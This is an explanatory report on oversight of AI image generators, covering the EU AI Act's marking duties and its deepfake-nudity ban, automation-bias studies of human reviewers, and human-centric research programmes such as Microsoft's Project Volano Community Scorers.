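Image generators mainly face marking duties under Article 50, which the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains:

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
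|---|---|---|
| Developers of newly released systems | Add marks that software can detect | 2 August 2026 |
| Developers of systems released before that date | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| Organisations and professionals who use AI | Visibly label deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. People who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons have no duty to label them, even if they post them on social media. Many of the people who used Grok to undress someone would probably fall under this exception.

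Lawmakers responded to such abuse with a ban that also took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A developer that did not intend its system for this purpose still breaks the rule if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

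This comes closer to requiring oversight than Article 50 does, because it makes adequate safeguards a condition of release. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which contains the amendments, suggests refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, abuse detection and a way for people to report images. It doesn't list human reviewers, though someone presumably has to act on the reports.

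The ban on images made without consent also does not cover realistic pictures of partly nude adults if no intimate parts are visible. Many of the "minimal attire" pictures that AI Forensics counted, including edits that put a woman in a bikini, could therefore fall outside the ban.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's draft guidelines on how to apply the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

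### Whether reviewers overrule the machine

All this assumes that a person who checks an AI system's decisions will notice when it is wrong. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people often don't. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, those students caught it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

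Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. The study didn't test image moderators, so the percentages may not apply to them. But a moderator who spends 30 seconds on a picture that software has already labelled is in a similar position, and has less time than most radiologists.

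In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. People mostly can't do what the policies expect, he says, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies nevertheless make governments feel safe about adopting faulty systems, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green would have an agency show that using the algorithm is appropriate, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it.

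Green was writing about governments, but the problem of blame applies to image services too. A company with 830 reviewers could say that a human checks every flagged image, then blame a reviewer when a terrible picture gets through, even though the cause might have been the decision to launch an editing tool without a proper filter.

This objection arguably applies only to bad oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers need enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. In practice, a reviewer needs time, information and the authority to stop a release or a system in use.

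Reviewers need enough time for each decision, and a target for fast responses can easily reduce that time. X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average. Its first quarterly figures met the target, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X was removing illegal material.

The information problem is harder for images. A reviewer can see that a picture shows a woman in a bikini but not whether she agreed to it. Giving reviewers more time also doesn't settle what counts as harmful, since groups often disagree about that. A service can avoid some of these judgements by limiting how users can edit photographs of real people, or by removing a concept from the model.

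Authority is probably the most neglected of the three. A moderator can usually delete a picture or suspend an account, but cannot switch off the feature that keeps producing such pictures. In the Grok case, deleting images one at a time could never have kept up, and only a change to the product reduced the number of new ones. At least one person who can change the product needs to see what the moderators see.

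Green's demand for evidence still applies, because a company can provide all three and still have reviewers who miss most of the harmful images. The company could test its reviewers by adding known violations to the queue and counting how many they catch. Airports similarly project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. OpenAI's card reports how often its software misses a prohibited image, but not how often its human reviewers do.

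## Research programmes on human-centric image generation

Human reviewers see a picture only after the model has learned how to make it. Several funded research programmes are trying to give people more influence before then, over the training data, the scoring or the controls.

### Stanford: concepts that people and models share

*Integrating Intelligence*, a Stanford project led by Maneesh Agrawala, starts from the problem that the model misreads what the user wants and the user can't predict what the model will do with a prompt. According to Stanford HAI's *2024 Hoffman-Yee Grant Recipients*, the researchers first want to identify the concepts that expert creators use when they make pictures, and how they clear up misunderstandings with colleagues. They then want to build generative tools around those concepts. Agrawala works with six co-investigators from computer science, psychology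 and education, including the psychologist Judith Fan.

A gift from the philanthropists Reid Hoffman and Michelle Yee funds the Hoffman-Yee grants. Stanford HAI (2024) chose six winners from 39 interested teams and reviewed the finalists' proposals for ethics. Each winner received $500,000 for the first year. In December 2025, Agrawala's team won up to $2 million more for the next two years, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Research Teams Receive New Hoffman-Yee Grant Funding for 2025* (2025).

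During the first year, the team studied the sketches and written instructions people produce for a computer-aided design, and the gestures and spoken instructions they use to get someone else to build a particular LEGO tower. The LEGO task has a right answer, so it is easy to see where an instruction failed. The findings may only partly carry over to illustration, which has no right answer.

It is unclear how much the experiments have influenced the tools. ControlNet, which Stanford HAI presents as one of the project's tools, came out in 2023, the year before the grant. The team also promised experiments on whether its tools help people create professional-quality content more easily. In the published user studies of ControlNet and the Scene Language, people judged finished results, which doesn't show whether the tools made those results easier to create.

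Stanford HAI reports that the team is working with the gaming platform Roblox on a system that lets players generate 3D objects from text while respecting a game's rules, so that nobody can make a weapon in a nonviolent game. It also says the project has informed product development at Roblox and at Reve, which makes creative tools, but doesn't say which products changed or how.

### Carnegie Mellon: artists and models side by side

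In a statement for the Packard Foundation, Jun-Yan Zhu, who leads the Generative Intelligence Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, asks whether AI is stealing artists' work and who should get credit. Zhu proposes a framework in which creators use large models but keep control of the creative process and receive proper compensation. The foundation is funding this work with a fellowship of $875,000 over five years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Zhu Named 2023 Packard Fellow for Work with Generative AI*.

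Carnegie Mellon University's *Generative Intelligence Lab* lists four areas of research:

- **Control:** helping creators direct a model's output more easily.
- **Reuse:** finding a suitable existing model and adapting it to a new style or task.
- **Coexistence:** letting creators opt in or out at any time, and crediting those who opt in.
- **Synthetic data:** using generated images to improve computer vision and robots.

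The third area sets the lab apart and has produced methods that other researchers can test, including concept removal and data attribution. The lab can estimate which pictures influenced an image, but compensation is still an aspiration because others must decide that this influence merits payment and provide the money.

Zhu's research has also been a foundation for image tools at Adobe and Nvidia. Software companies have much more reason to adopt better controls, which customers will pay for, than to adopt a method for identifying whom they owe.

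Stanford funded a related project in 2024, *Data in the Age of Generative AI*, led by James Zou. It aimed to trace AI outputs to specific training data, with a focus on law and medicine. Of the six winning teams, only Zou's was missing from the list of those that received more money in 2025, and Stanford HAI gives no reason.

### Microsoft: communities define a good picture

Microsoft's People-Centric AI research area, whose contacts are Siân Lindley and Katja Hofmann, lists nine projects. Several concern games, interfaces or tools for thinking. *Project Volano* deals most directly with generated pictures, and its first stated goal is to help historically marginalised communities shape how AI-generated media portray them.

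In Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge*, Anja Thieme, who leads the team with Cecily Morrison, explains that models may give people with dwarfism pointed ears because the web contains so many pictures of fantasy dwarves. In *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024), 25 people with disabilities discussed generated images in focus groups and repeatedly found the same reductive stereotypes. These participants could criticise the images and suggest improvements, but Project Volano goes further and has people define the standard.

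*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes three months of work between Microsoft and three organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. Microsoft chose where to start before recruiting them, using a review by two disability experts of images made from 662 prompts covering ten types of disability. The experts found more defects in pictures of people with dwarfism and people who are blind or have low vision. Microsoft paid the organisations, and a staff member from each is a co-author.

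The process has six steps:

1. Members pick a few photographs that matter to them and explain why.
2. They use the explanations to settle on three to five themes, such as education or work.
3. They collect about 400 real photographs on those themes, describe each one and mark important details, such as a braille display.
4. The researchers turn 100 of the descriptions into prompts, and three image models each make a picture from every prompt.
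5. A lead chosen to speak for the community rates the 300 pictures from 1 to 5.
6. The researchers fine-tune a vision-language model, Phi-4-Multimodal, to predict those ratings.

The result is a *Community Scorer*, a reward model for one community. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) tests it on 90 to 120 new pictures per community, which the same leads rated. The measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match:

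| Scorer | Blind and low-vision people, Kenya | People of short stature, Kenya | Little people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without community ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

If we ignore ties, a τ of 0.50 means the scorer puts about 75% of pairs in the same order as the lead, and 0.22 means about 61%. HPSv2 was trained on roughly 798,000 human choices between images and still did worse than scorers built on a few hundred ratings, though for the first group the gap is within the margin of error. The ratings clearly improved Phi-4, but the advantage over LLaVAScore, an existing AI judge, could be due to chance.

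The researchers also simulated a filter that keeps only pictures with a predicted rating of at least 4. Untrained Phi-4 let through 95% to 100% of the pictures that the leads had rated 1 or 2. The Community Scorers let through 20% to 50% of them and kept 69% to 90% of the good ones. The Community Scorers would be useful for choosing between several candidates, but they would discard a fair number of good pictures.

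Each scorer is trained on one community lead's ratings. The leads had spent a long time building consensus in their communities, but members of a group often disagree, and the scorers can't reflect that. When the lead for blind and low-vision people in Kenya rated pictures a second time, agreement with the first ratings was only 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a scorer can hardly be expected to match that lead's ratings much more closely. The researchers also removed pictures of deformed bodies before the leads saw them, to spare them distress, so nobody knows how the scorers handle the worst failures.

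### Denmark and Singapore

The Technical University of Denmark (DTU) has a project on active human labelling, called ACHiLLES, that runs from November 2023 to May 2027. DTU describes it in terms of diffusion models that people guide with feedback, but Independent Research Fund Denmark, which funds it, says in *Dimitrios Papadopoulos* that it is meant to make labelling pictures cheaper and more accurate, mainly for models that recognise what a picture shows. Papadopoulos, who leads the project, also gives visual recognition as a research focus. The project is therefore probably relevant to image generation only indirectly, through the labels that generators and reward models learn from.

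Papadopoulos plans to test methods in which people label images in rounds while software trains them and is meant to catch their mistakes. The tests will use real annotators instead of relying on simulations. The methods are also of interest to anyone who collects ratings. They should help with tasks such as counting fingers, but they would be riskier for questions of taste, because the training could lead annotators to agree with the software, and their agreement would then be poor evidence that it was right.

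Another Danish project, Aarhus University's *Human-AI Collaboration (HAIC-III)*, comes from the humanities. It aims to study generative AI as a cultural interface, using methods from art and design, and to experiment with alternatives to the usual interfaces. It runs from 2025 to 2028 with Danish public research funding. The university also wants the project to give public libraries the skills to help citizens understand generative AI critically. HAIC-III is the only one of these programmes that uses making art as a research method, but it covers more than images, and its stated results are still goals.

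*AI Drawing Partner* (Davis and Rafner, 2025), from a separate project with an Aarhus researcher, presents a working agent that draws with a person and automatically records how the collaboration develops. Davis and Rafner tried it in ten drawing sessions, enough to demonstrate the recording method but not to show that people draw better or enjoy drawing more with the agent.

In *Mario MICHELESSA personal page*, the doctoral student Mario Michelessa describes a planned system at the National University of Singapore that would generate pictures of rare aircraft defects for use as training data. An expert would review the pictures and give feedback. The review depends on expertise rather than taste because the pictures can be factually wrong. The project belongs to the Descartes programme of CNRS@CREATE, the Singapore arm of France's national research centre.

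### Where each programme involves people

| Programme | Stage | Who takes part | What they do | Results or plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, *Integrating Intelligence* | Steering | People doing design and building tasks | Show how they explain ideas to each other | Tools whose output people have rated |
| Carnegie Mellon, Generative Intelligence Lab | Data, steering | Artists and users | Withdraw work, receive credit, control output | Tested removal and attribution methods |
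| Microsoft, Project Volano | Data, scoring | Disability organisations | Supply photographs, define and rate good pictures | Tested scorers and a simulated filter |
| DTU, ACHiLLES | Data | Annotators | Label images with help from software | Planned experiments with annotators |
| Aarhus, HAIC-III | Steering | Artists, designers, libraries | Explore other interfaces | Planned interfaces and library work |
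| Singapore, Descartes project | Data | Aircraft experts | Review generated defects | Planned system |

The programmes cover the three levels of the agenda that Chen and colleagues proposed (values, intents and abilities), but none is mainly about who should be able to stop a release. Microsoft's filter comes closest, but it only works on individual pictures.

### Workshops

Researchers also meet at workshops held at the big computer-vision conferences. These help set priorities and give people somewhere to publish, but they aren't research programmes, and a topic can appear in a call for papers without anyone having funding to work on it. Three such workshops took place in 2026.

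The organisers of CVPR's *Multimodal Alignment for a Pluralistic Society* (MAPS) asked for work on models that default to western perspectives. They wanted researchers from the social sciences and humanities to help define terms such as "culture", and invited papers on every stage from data collection to post-training. They also announced a contest in adapting pictures for other cultures, as people already do with films and advertisements. They said the best AI systems had very low success rates at this.

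CVPR's *2nd Workshop on Human-Interactive Generation and Editing* (HiGen) had a more technical theme. Its organisers asked for ways to create and edit images, video and 3D scenes with flexible interaction and many kinds of control signal. This is close to the Stanford team's work on building tools, but it does not include the psychological side of that team's research.

ECCV's *Human-AI Co-Creation*, held in Malmö in October, started from the observation that people often begin with a vague idea and change it as they work. The organisers, from the universities of Verona and Trento and the design-software companies Canva and Adobe, asked how AI could support that process while people stay in control of meaning and authorship, and called for better ways to evaluate it. All four invited speakers were technical researchers, two of them from Adobe and Canva, and it might have been useful to include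 a working illustrator.

### Who sets the questions

Artists and affected groups have had more influence on researchers' answers than on their choice of questions. At Stanford, creators are mostly research subjects and the intended users of tools. Zhu's questions about consent and credit closely match what artists ask for in interviews and surveys, but the lab chose those questions itself.

Project Volano gives outsiders the most authority. Advocacy organisations choose the themes, the photographs and the standard for a good picture. The leads found it hard to compare two pictures that failed in different ways, so the researchers used ratings instead. But Microsoft chose which disabilities to start with, and its researchers wrote the test prompts. Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that the balance of power between an advocacy organisation and its members may vary.

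That concern is stronger for Ottobock, a newer partner that makes prosthetics. In Microsoft's *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses*, Ottobock's Martin Böhm says that the community decides what counts as good representation. A group of people with limb differences does select and annotate the images, but Ottobock assembled that group and has a commercial interest in pictures of people wearing prostheses. Someone who prefers not to wear one could reasonably want a different library.

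### How company feedback differs

University research and company research are hard to separate. Microsoft Research publishes its methods, and researchers from Canva, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley worked on the Community Scorers. There is a clearer difference between research into what people want and the feedback that companies collect to improve a product.

Arena's reward model was trained on about 5 million votes, roughly 17,000 times the 300 ratings planned for each Community Scorer. Alibaba and ByteDance also use human feedback to tune commercial models, while most of the academic projects study small groups or build prototypes.

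More votes wouldn't necessarily achieve the same result, though. A public vote estimates what most voters prefer, and few voters know what a braille display should look like. Thieme and colleagues cite a study by Hall and colleagues in which annotators from outside a region tended to prefer exaggerated, stereotypical pictures of it to realistic ones. A large vote is still the better tool for a developer who wants most customers to like a portrait.

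The other difference is power. In November 2024, some artists whom OpenAI had invited to test its video model Sora leaked access to it to protest what they saw as unpaid testing and publicity. McKelvey (2024) describes OpenAI's product launches as offering "participation without power". The artists could tell OpenAI what they thought of Sora, but had no formal say in how it used their comments.

The organisations in Project Volano have somewhat more leverage. They own their libraries, decide whether to share them, and can remove a person's photograph if that person changes their mind. But removing it from the library wouldn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it, and Microsoft still decides whether its own image products use a Community Scorer.
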